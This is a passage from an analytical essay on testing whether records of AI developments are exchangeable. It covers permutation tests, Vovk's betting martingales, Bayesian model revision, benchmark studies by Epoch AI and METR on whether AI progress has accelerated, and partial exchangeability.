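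A permutation test compares this order with random reorderings of the same 30 observations. The test works because, as Zabell explains, exchangeability makes all orderings with the same counts equally likely, whatever the prior distribution over frequencies. It therefore applies to every exchangeable model, including De Morgan–Ewens and Pitman, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

A kind first appears in the last ten places only if all its observations fall there. For a kind with count c, a random reordering does this with probability C(10, c)/C(30, c), where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. Adding these probabilities over the ten kinds gives the expected number of first appearances in the last ten:

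$$4(0.3333)+0.1034+2(0.0296)+0.0077+0.0004+0.00001\approx 1.50.$$

The four singletons account for most of this total. The ordered record has six first appearances where random reordering would put about one and a half.

To find the probability of six or more, count the possible contents of the last ten places. There are C(30, 10) = 30,045,015 ways to choose which observations go there. A choice with at least six complete kinds must include all four singletons, since otherwise the six smallest kinds available would need 11 places. The remaining six places must then hold two more complete kinds, and there are few ways to arrange this:

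- F with D, or F with E, takes five places and leaves one for any of 21 other observations, which gives 42 choices.
- D with E fills all six places, which gives one choice.
- F with C also fills all six, which gives one more.

That makes 44 choices out of 30,045,015, or about 1.5 in a million. Multiplying two probabilities gives the same answer. The first, that all four singletons land in the last ten, is 10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28 × 7/27, or 0.00766. The second is 44/230,230, because 44 of the 230,230 ways to fill the other six places complete two more kinds.

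| First appearances in the last 10 | Share of random reorderings |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 14% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% |
| 5 or more | 0.05% |
| 6 or more | 0.00015% |

These percentages assume that the forecaster chose to compare the last ten observations with the first 20 before looking at the order. If she looked first and cut the record where the contrast was greatest, they overstate the evidence. A record of 30 has 29 possible cuts, so a safe correction multiplies the percentage by 29. With six first appearances, the evidence is still strong after the correction, at about 4 in 100,000, but with four, 1.6% becomes 48%. A more precise method finds the cut with the greatest contrast in the actual record and in every reordering, then compares those contrasts.

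The problem gets worse if the forecaster can divide the record in ways other than by date. Seidenfeld gives the extreme case in *How a (radical) Subjectivist can revise a statistical model*. Someone free to choose the split can always find a perfect pattern in 20 trials with ten successes by putting the successes in one group and the failures in the other.

The forecaster also can't infer from a tiny probability what kind of order she has found. If each kind arrived in one unbroken burst, and the ten bursts came in random order, nothing would be changing over time. The last ten places would still contain six or more first appearances whenever the last six bursts totalled ten observations or fewer. This happens in 4 of 210 cases, or 1.9%, which is about 13,000 times the probability under exchangeability. The repeats of A, B, C and D in the ordered record are too scattered to fit this explanation,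 but a forecaster who had looked only at the first appearances wouldn't know that. The same six "new" kinds could also have appeared without any change in the developments themselves if whoever compiled the record had started splitting broad categories after observation 20.

### Betting against exchangeability as data arrive

A permutation test is designed for a complete dataset. A forecaster who follows AI keeps receiving new observations, and if she repeats an ordinary significance test after each one, she is likely to eventually get a false alarm. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews a method that avoids this problem, in which a gambler bets against exchangeability and the winnings measure the evidence against it. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces the method to work by Vovk and others in 2003.

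After each observation, the tester gives every observation so far a score for how strange it looks among the rest. The scores may depend on the contents of the record but not on its order. The newest observation then receives a p-value,

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i:\alpha_i>\alpha_n\}+u_n\,\#\{i:\alpha_i=\alpha_n\}}{n},$$

where αᵢ is the score of observation i, # means "the number of", and uₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A small p-value means that few observations are as strange as the newest one. Under exchangeability the newest observation is equally likely to hold any rank, and it follows that the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

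The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values will not be spread evenly. Before each observation, the gambler picks a betting function f, which is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The bet then multiplies the capital by f(pₙ). If exchangeability holds, each bet is fair, so the expected capital after the next bet equals the present capital. A process with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero is a test martingale.

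Ville's inequality limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck:

$$P(\text{the capital ever reaches } c)\le \frac{1}{c}.$$

A gambler who stops on reaching c finishes with at least c whenever she gets there. Her average final capital in a fair game can't exceed the 1 she started with, so her chance of reaching c is at most 1/c. A tester who raises the alarm when her capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, no matter how often she looks.

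*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the Simple Jumper more than any other betting rule. The rule divides the capital equally among three accounts, with ε = −1, 0 and 1, and multiplies each account by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) after each new p-value p. The first account gains when p is below 0.5, the third gains when p is above 0.5, and the second doesn't bet. Before each bet, the rule takes 1% of the money from each account and splits the total equally among the three, so capital can move to another account if the pattern of p-values changes.

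Vovk's method lets the gambler see only the p-values. If the gambler could use the raw observations, the only strategies that are fair under every exchangeable distribution would be those that never win or lose anything. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) points out that, because of this restriction, the guarantee covers only decisions to stop that depend on the p-values, so a forecaster who ends the test because a dramatic result made the news loses the guarantee.

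The method has worked very well in experiments on data with a known order. Vovk ran one martingale on 9,298 handwritten digits from a standard dataset whose order is known not to be random. Its capital finished at 4.71 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in their original order and at 0.0142 after a random shuffle.

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, gives a more detailed comparison, using 6,497 Portuguese wines, 1,599 red and the rest white. A version of the Simple Jumper used the first 1,599 wines as a starting sample and bet on the other 4,898. When all the wines were shuffled together, its capital fell to about 10⁻⁸. When the reds came first and each colour was shuffled separately, it rose to about 10³⁹. The dataset's original order, which also puts the reds first, gave about 10⁵⁶, so the order within each colour evidently mattered too. Betting on the spread and skew of the p-values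 as well as their average raised the last figure to about 10⁸⁹.

These datasets are far larger than most records of AI developments, but the invented record shows what happens on a smaller scale. An observation counts as strange here if it is a singleton, meaning that its kind has appeared exactly once so far. When an observation of a new kind arrives, its p-value lies between 0 and s/n, where s is the number of singletons among the n observations, including the new one. The upper limit is the Good–Turing estimate, which here gives the fair price of a bet that the newest observation is a singleton.

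Suppose the gambler bets half the capital each time that the p-value will be below 0.2, at fair odds that return five times the stake. A win triples the capital and a loss halves it. All six new kinds in the last ten observations produce wins, since s/n is at most 4/30 when they arrive. Even if all four repeats produce losses, the capital grows by a factor of 3⁶/2⁴, or about 46.

By Ville's inequality, a gain of that size has a probability of at most 1 in 46 under exchangeability, which is much weaker evidence than 1.5 in a million. The gain also depends on starting to bet at observation 21. A gambler who made the same bet from the beginning would typically win about four of the first 20 rounds and lose the rest, leaving 3⁴/2¹⁶, or roughly 1/800, of the original capital. The later 46-fold gain would bring that to only 0.06 of the original capital, so the test would never raise an alarm.

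Vovk and colleagues describe this loss of capital before a change as a well-known disadvantage. One remedy is to compare the current capital with its lowest earlier value and raise the alarm when the ratio reaches c. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then no longer limited to 1/c. The tester has only the weaker guarantee that the first false alarm takes at least c observations on average. Hallberg Szabadváry instead splits the capital among five versions of the betting rule, one of which in effect never bets, so the total can't fall below a fifth of its starting value.

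### How much a short record can show

The ordered record is an extreme case, and the permutation test could easily miss a more realistic change. Three first appearances in the last ten observations would be twice the number expected from random reordering, but 14% of reorderings have three or more. With these counts, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the last ten observations include at least four first appearances.

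In a small record, even the most extreme order may not be statistically significant. If one kind appears nine times in ten observations and another appears once, the most extreme order puts the single appearance last, which happens in 10% of reorderings. A list of milestones is as untestable as Davidson's 64 failures. Every milestone is of a different kind, so every reordering shows the same pattern of new kinds.

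Sequential tests usually need even more data. Hallberg Szabadváry found that after the wines changed from white to red, the Simple Jumper took a median of 86 observations to reach a capital of 100, and a more flexible rule took 83. The delay depends heavily on the score. In a similar experiment by Vovk and colleagues, the median ranged from 29 observations, with a score that measured how far each wine was from those already seen, to 720 with a poorly suited score. At least a quarter of the runs with that score hadn't raised the alarm after 1,000 red wines.

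The Simple Jumper cannot detect a change that affects only the last ten observations of a record. Each bet can multiply its capital by at most 1.5, so even ten perfect bets would turn 1 into only about 58.

Gradual or subtle changes take longer to detect. Vovk also tested a record of 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company, and the capital ended at 100.50, just above the usual threshold. None of the variants he tried detected a change before about the 650th absence. One variant, which used two more facts about each employee and slightly different settings, ended at 3,446.75. Ville's inequality holds for each variant separately, but an analyst who tries several and reports the best has the same problem as one who chooses the cut after seeing the data.

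With a few dozen observations, a passed test is weak evidence for exchangeability. Assuming exchangeability until a test rejects it would heavily favour that assumption, especially in a field where people have good independent reasons to think the pace is changing. A forecaster with such reasons shouldn't wait for a significant result before using a model that allows for change.

### Whether a failed test justifies giving up exchangeability

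For de Finetti, exchangeability is a judgement that expresses what someone knows, so strictly speaking no test can show it to be false. A failed test means that something happened that anyone holding that judgement considered almost impossible. Most people would then want to change their minds, but they can't do so using the standard Bayesian method.

That method is conditioning, which means replacing the probability of each event with its probability given the data. Suppose a forecaster is certain of exchangeability and has a record of n observations. Her probability for any continuation is now the prior probability of the record followed by that continuation, divided by the prior probability of the record. Reordering the continuation doesn't change either number, so future observations are still exchangeable for her, however strong a trend the record shows.

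A reader's comment on Andrew Gelman's blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) objects to assuming exchangeability from the start. The reader compares two 24-digit sequences of zeros and ones, each containing twelve ones. One looks random, while the other has three zeros, then twelve ones, then nine zeros. Anyone who starts with exchangeability is committed to making the same prediction after either sequence. To predict differently after seeing the second, she must drop her model and violate coherence, the consistency between her earlier and later probabilities that conditioning preserves. The reader believes Gelman, a statistician, is willing to do this.

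One way to avoid the objection is never to be certain of exchangeability. This applies what statisticians call Cromwell's rule, that nothing that might be true should be given probability zero. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, argues that reasonable beliefs were never exchangeable. If twenty coin flips alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, he thinks the next flip is more likely to be heads than tails. Exchangeability rules out this reasoning because it requires the same prediction after any sequence of ten heads and ten tails, whatever their order. He thinks anyone without further information should spread belief over stable chances, fixed patterns and processes in which each outcome depends on the one before.

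Someone who mostly believes in exchangeability can coherently change her mind if she starts with even a small doubt. Suppose she uses Laplace's rule when she assumes exchangeability. Under that assumption, the probability of this exact alternating sequence is 1 in 21 × 184,756, or about 1 in 3.9 million. Under the hypothesis that the flips will alternate, starting with heads, its probability is 1. If she initially gave that hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance of being true, conditioning alone would make her about 80% sure of it.

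Seidenfeld discusses a version of this strategy that goes back to de Finetti. In a drug trial, for example, an investigator could allow men and women to have different success rates while giving a high prior probability to the rates being nearly equal. The investigator would then learn from the data whether sex matters. One difficulty Seidenfeld raises is that the investigator must decide beforehand which factors to include, from an endless list of candidates such as age, number of siblings and favourite music. Another is that men and women could have equal success rates while the sequence still had a pattern, for instance if one partner in every couple did well exactly when the other did badly.

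The first difficulty seems more serious for forecasts of AI. A mixed prior can respond only to the kinds of change that its author thought to include. She can't list every way that order might matter in advance, much as the traveller who had never heard of pandas couldn't have listed them.

The other reply accepts that people sometimes have to drop a model without conditioning. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, holds that science needs two kinds of inference, criticism and estimation. On this view, conditioning belongs to estimation, which takes a model for granted, while a permutation test belongs to criticism and may lead someone to reject the model. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend this kind of model checking in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013). Hill (1988), in *A Theory of Bayesian Data Analysis*, says much of the work should be done after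 the data arrive for a practical reason, because people have too little time and too few other resources to think everything through beforehand.

In *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) regard judgements of similarity as more basic than judgements of probability and as central to all statistical work, even when nobody has specified any probabilities. If they are right, a forecaster who stops treating the observations of 2026 as similar to those of 2016 is revising the judgement on which her probabilities rested, so it would be odd to hold her to those probabilities afterwards.

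Seidenfeld, who works within the subjectivist tradition, suggests how a forecaster might replace a model that assumes exchangeability. She first uses a significance test in the style of the statistician R. A. Fisher to find that the data are surprising under her model. She then looks for a model that would make them unsurprising, a step that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. For example, in an alternating sequence of ten ones and ten zeros, all the ones fall in the odd-numbered places, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756 under exchangeability. A model with separate success rates for odd and even places would make this pattern unsurprising. In Peirce's account, abduction shows only that a hypothesis is worth testing, so she still has to test the new model on data that didn't suggest it.

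The reader on Gelman's blog doesn't object to any of this as practice, but argues that Bayesians who work this way can't also claim that coherence makes their methods superior. That seems a fair point about the debate between schools of statistics, but it gives a forecaster little reason to keep a model that has failed. Hardly anyone who adopts exchangeability is certain of it. Someone who would drop it after a one-in-a-million result already had doubts but never put a number on them.

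But model checking doesn't determine how far beliefs should move. The figure of 1.5 in a million is the probability of so extreme an order if the invented record is exchangeable. The probability that the record is exchangeable is a different quantity, which also depends on how plausible the alternatives were beforehand and how well they predict the same order. A forecaster can partly address this by writing down, before she looks at the order, which alternatives she takes seriously and how probable she thinks each one is. For the invented record, she would have to base that list on what she knew from elsewhere, because the first 20 observations contain no hint of the last ten.

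## Evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed

A forecaster who suspects that order matters in a short record needs evidence from outside that record. For AI, most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. Several studies find that scores have risen faster since 2024, but they differ on when the change happened, how large it was and what caused it.

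### Eight curves for four measures

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because early models score close to 0% on it and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They assume that

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

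where C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α controls how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This lets the researchers compare models that never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

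Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in this index and three other measures. The first was the logarithm of the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two were an index built from mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

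Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant pace. Another consisted of two lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once, and the other five were curves that rose ever more steeply. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

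Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures. The two separate lines predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the rising curves did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't give a precise growth rate. The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on conditions like those in WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

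Three measures out of four is weaker evidence because the measures overlap. The capabilities index and the mathematics index both use results from FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of a school competition, so anything odd about those tests affects both. The choice of curves also benefits from hindsight, since nobody would have proposed a separate line for reasoning models before OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Checking predictions against later data penalises a curve that fits noise, but it doesn't remove this benefit.

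### Dating the 2024 break

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the 10 non-reasoning models and the 13 reasoning models that had set records on the index. The non-reasoning line rose 6 points a year and the reasoning line rose 14. But in an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and mentioned a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Ho and colleagues also put the break in April 2024, when the slope on their scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

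The April date may be a side effect of fitting a broken line whose two pieces have to meet. When OpenAI's o1-mini became the first reasoning model to set a record, in September 2024, it scored about 4 points above the non-reasoning trend, so the best score jumped and also began to rise faster. The fitted line can't jump, so it has to bend early to reach the higher scores. The steeper of Epoch's two lines, extended backwards, crosses the other in early February 2024. We should therefore expect a jump in September to produce a bend in roughly April.

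Scores also shift when Epoch recalculates the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the earlier analysis, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in the later one. Each score moved by about a point, which is roughly a month of progress at the recent pace.

The latest data suggest that progress may have sped up again. Extended to 12 November 2026, the trend line for reasoning models reaches 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, about five months ahead of the line and just below the top of the interval. If the trend hadn't changed, about one new record in twenty would be that high, so a single model is only weak evidence of a change.

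### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Further evidence of a recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

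The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

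The second range is more informative for a forecaster. The confidence interval is calculated from a single analysis, whereas the wider range shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

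METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster. METR's conclusion about acceleration deserves weight because METR is outside the company and saw the data, but other outsiders can't check most of the evidence or repeat the analysis.

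METR also made a rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasts because a speed-up from AI doing research may compound, while one from a single new training method may not.

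These uncertainties make it hard to decide whether a speed-up has passed a fixed threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the research speed-up from AI below a factor of two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

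### How the breakpoint changes the estimate

An estimated speed-up compares the slope before a chosen date with the slope after it, so the estimate depends on the date chosen. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, are an example. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope on the company's index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the break to Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, gives a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

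The slope before the break is almost the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the slope afterwards. With the later break, that slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview and its announcement date, only two months after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the slope would have been about half as steep.

The table compares the estimates so far.

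| Measure | Break | Slope after ÷ slope before |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' scale | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, line with one bend | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, separate lines | September 2024 | about 2.2 |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's index, METR's estimate | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's index, break at Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.86 |
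| Anthropic's index, break at Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.28 |

The measured pace also depends on the starting point for Claude Fable 5.2's record. The best score on Epoch's index rose at about 27 points a year, nearly twice the trend, when measured from the previous Claude Fable model in June 2026, but at about 19 points a year when measured from GPT-5 in August 2025.

Mythos Preview could also have been a one-off jump. On Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and reports that including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.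 dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. A forecaster who accepts this fit should expect slower future progress than one who attributes the whole gain to a steeper slope.

Another objection concerns what METR's break represents. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The second break might therefore be the effect of large-scale reasoning training reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

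Epoch's public scores support the later date for Anthropic. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. This seriously challenges the claim that AI assistance caused most of the speed-up, but not the finding that Anthropic's pace changed. METR's guess, however, applies to the current acceleration and allows for other causes in late 2025.

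An industry-wide trend can accelerate even when no company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. He describes OpenAI as growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total rose. The best score on a benchmark index can also accelerate when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead.

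### How well a break can be detected

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew whether the pace had changed. A typical simulation had about 60 new models a year, each tested on a quarter of the available benchmarks. The method fitted a line with one bend to the best models and raised an alarm if the slope after the bend was large enough compared with the slope before it.

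With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Detection depended more on noise than on the size of the acceleration. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long on average, while a fourfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a twofold one.

False alarms were the method's main weakness. When Ho and colleagues simulated a constant pace, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has recently doubled. Even if the method always detected a real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely after a doubling as at a constant pace, so it would raise her probability to about 40%. The researchers therefore recommend treating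 an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

The method can also miss changes that most researchers accept. With a threshold of a doubling, it would not have flagged the 2024 break, an estimated 1.95-fold increase.

### Objections to capability indices

Capability indices have no natural unit, so whether progress has accelerated can depend on the scale. Ho and colleagues find that the time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, is roughly proportional to exp(3.69C), where C is capability on their scale. If capability rises steadily by 0.55 units a year, the time horizon grows about 7.6-fold every year, so progress measured in hours accelerates.

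Stretching or shifting the scale multiplies both slopes by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change, but bending the scale does change it. The data don't clearly favour one shape. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted about equally well. A better answer is that a smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create a sudden change in slope at a particular date. This helps only if the data can distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, and Epoch's comparison of eight curves suggests that they often can't.

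Saturated benchmarks are less of a problem, because the index combines easy tests with hard ones. However, the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well. Ho and colleagues also refitted their model 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. This supports the estimate of the average pace, but it doesn't test whether the change of pace would also appear in the subsets.

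Developers might also be training their models to score well on popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with ones they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. But this kind of tuning would look like an acceleration only if it increased over time, because a constant advantage would raise every score without changing the slope.

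The most important limitation for forecasters is the choice of tasks. Epoch notes that the three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts, and companies have deliberately targeted them. Lorica makes a similar point about METR's evidence, much of which comes from tasks with clear answers. Even if the acceleration is real, it may be weak evidence about progress on work that is hard to grade.

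### From faster progress to new kinds

All these studies measure how quickly scores rise over calendar time. They are good evidence that the rate hasn't been constant since 2023, with stronger evidence for the 2024 break than for a later one. But none of them counts kinds of development, so they can't show by themselves that a record of those kinds isn't exchangeable. A model can gain many index points by getting better at tasks written years ago, and someone can find a new use for an existing model without changing its score.

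To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs an assumption about how capability produces novelty. The simplest is that each index point brings the same number of new kinds, which gives

$$\text{novelty per observation}=\frac{\text{new kinds per point}\times\text{points per year}}{\text{observations per year}}.$$

Suppose one new kind appears for every seven points. At 14 points and ten observations a year, two observations in ten are new. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, the share that is new depends on how many observations there are.

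| Points per year | Observations per year | New kinds per year | Share of observations that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 28 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 28 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 28 | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The same acceleration can double the novelty probability, leave it unchanged or halve it, because progress can accelerate by the calendar without accelerating per observation. Nobody has measured the number of new kinds per point, either. There is little reason to expect that number to be constant, since some gains might open up a whole field while others only make existing uses more reliable.

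The trend studies are more directly useful for testing the order of a record, because they supply dates at which to cut it. The invented record had four first appearances in its last ten observations, and correcting for a cut chosen after looking at the record raised the p-value from 1.6% to 48%. Suppose instead that the forecaster takes September 2024 from Epoch's analysis as the date of the cut, and that observation 21 was the first to arrive after it. She then doesn't need to correct for all 29 cuts. If she also tries April 2024 and October 2025, she can multiply the smallest of the three p-values by three, which would raise 1.6% to about 5%.

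This works only if the date comes from evidence separate from the record. If the record lists reasoning models as a new kind, the forecaster would be counting their arrival twice, once for moving the index and once as a first appearance.

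## Partial exchangeability and the Diaconis–Freedman theorems

A history of AI can be divided into two periods at a date chosen for reasons outside the record, such as September 2024. A forecaster who no longer believes that all her observations are exchangeable may still believe that their order is uninformative within each period. De Finetti proposed this weaker assumption in 1938. In 1980 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved the consequences of a related assumption, which concerns how often one kind of observation follows another. They also showed how closely de Finetti's original theorem holds for short sequences.

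### Separate groups, one joint prior

Fortini and Petrone recount de Finetti's example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, an observer may treat all the tosses as one exchangeable sequence. If they are completely different, she may treat the tosses as two unrelated sequences, so that she learns nothing about one coin from tosses of the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one still affect her forecast for the other, but less directly. The two groups of tosses could also come from one coin, tossed by two people or at different temperatures.

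De Finetti's partial exchangeability means that reordering the observations within a group leaves the probability unchanged, while swapping observations between groups may change it. Suppose one coin is tossed twice and a second coin once. Heads then tails on the first coin, with heads on the second, must be as probable as the same result with the first coin's tosses reversed. Two heads on the first coin and tails on the second may have a different probability, although that outcome also has two heads and one tail.

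De Finetti's theorem extends to this case. Take two groups that could each continue forever, with t known kinds, and let the counts be m₁, …, mₜ in one group and n₁, …, nₜ in the other. The probability of the two sequences is then

$$\int p_1^{m_1}\cdots p_t^{m_t}\;q_1^{n_1}\cdots q_t^{n_t}\,d\mu(p,q).$$

Each group has its own long-run frequencies, p and q, and μ is a joint prior over both. If μ puts all its probability on p = q, the two groups form one exchangeable sequence. If p and q are independent under μ, neither group carries information about the other.

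Suppose the first coin lands heads on nine of its ten tosses. By Laplace's rule, the chance of heads on its next toss is 10/12, or 0.83. An observer who is certain that both coins have the same frequency gives the second coin the same 0.83 before anyone has tossed it. If she thinks the frequencies are unrelated, she gives it 0.5, and if she considers the two hypotheses equally likely, she gives it 0.67. More tosses of the first coin won't help her choose between the hypotheses, because her predictions for that coin are the same under both, so she has to toss the second. A forecaster at the start of a new period of AI progress is in the same position. Until the period has produced some observations, her estimate depends on a judgement about how closely it resembles the old one.

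### Three estimates from one record

We treat the first 20 observations of the invented record as one group and the last 10 as another. The later group is E, E, F, G, A, H, F, I, E, J, and we assume for now that the next observation will belong to it.

| Observations used | Event | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, pooled | The next kind is new to the record | 4/30 ≈ 0.13 |
| The last 10 alone | The next kind is new to the later group | 5/10 = 0.5 |
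| The last 10, compared with all 30 | The next kind is new to the record | 4/10 = 0.4 |

Five kinds (A, G, H, I and J) appear exactly once in the later group, which gives the estimate of 5/10. But A had already appeared seven times among the first 20 observations, so an estimate for unprecedented developments should exclude it. Only G, H, I and J appear exactly once in the whole record, which gives 4/10.

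The estimate of 4/10 comes from the same argument as the ordinary Good–Turing estimate, but the reorderings involve only the later group's ten members and the one still to come. If order is uninformative within the later group, whatever the earlier group contains, each of these eleven is equally likely to be a singleton among all 31 observations, so

$$P(\text{the next kind is new to the record})=\frac{E[\text{members of the later group that are singletons among all 31}]}{11}.$$

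Using the ten available members instead of eleven, as Good did, gives 4/10. The earlier observations only determine which kinds no longer count as new.

The difference between 5/10 and 4/10, which is 1/10, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind seen in the earlier group but not yet in the later one. In the invented record, those kinds are B, C and D.

The pooled 4/30 is an average of 0/20 for the earlier group and 4/10 for the later one, weighted by group size. It would be a sensible estimate if the next observation had a two-thirds chance of resembling the earlier group. If the next observation belongs to the later group, pooling makes the estimate too low by including 20 observations from a time when new kinds had almost stopped appearing.

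This correction makes the estimate much less precise. Reclassifying one singleton moves the pooled estimate by 0.03 but the later group's estimate by 0.1. The result also depends on where the later group starts. The estimate is 4/15 (0.27) if the group starts at observation 16 and 3/5 (0.6) if it starts at observation 26. A group containing only the final J would give an estimate of 1. As with the permutation test, the forecaster needs to choose the boundary before looking at the order, or use a model that infers where groups begin.

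### What one group can teach about another

The estimate of 4/10 doesn't use how often the earlier kinds appeared, but a model with a joint prior can also use those counts. Fortini and Petrone describe one in which every group has its own De Morgan–Ewens urn. Whenever someone draws the black ball from a group's urn, the colour comes from a shared "oracle urn", which is also a De Morgan–Ewens urn. That colour may be one that other groups already have or one that is new to all of them.

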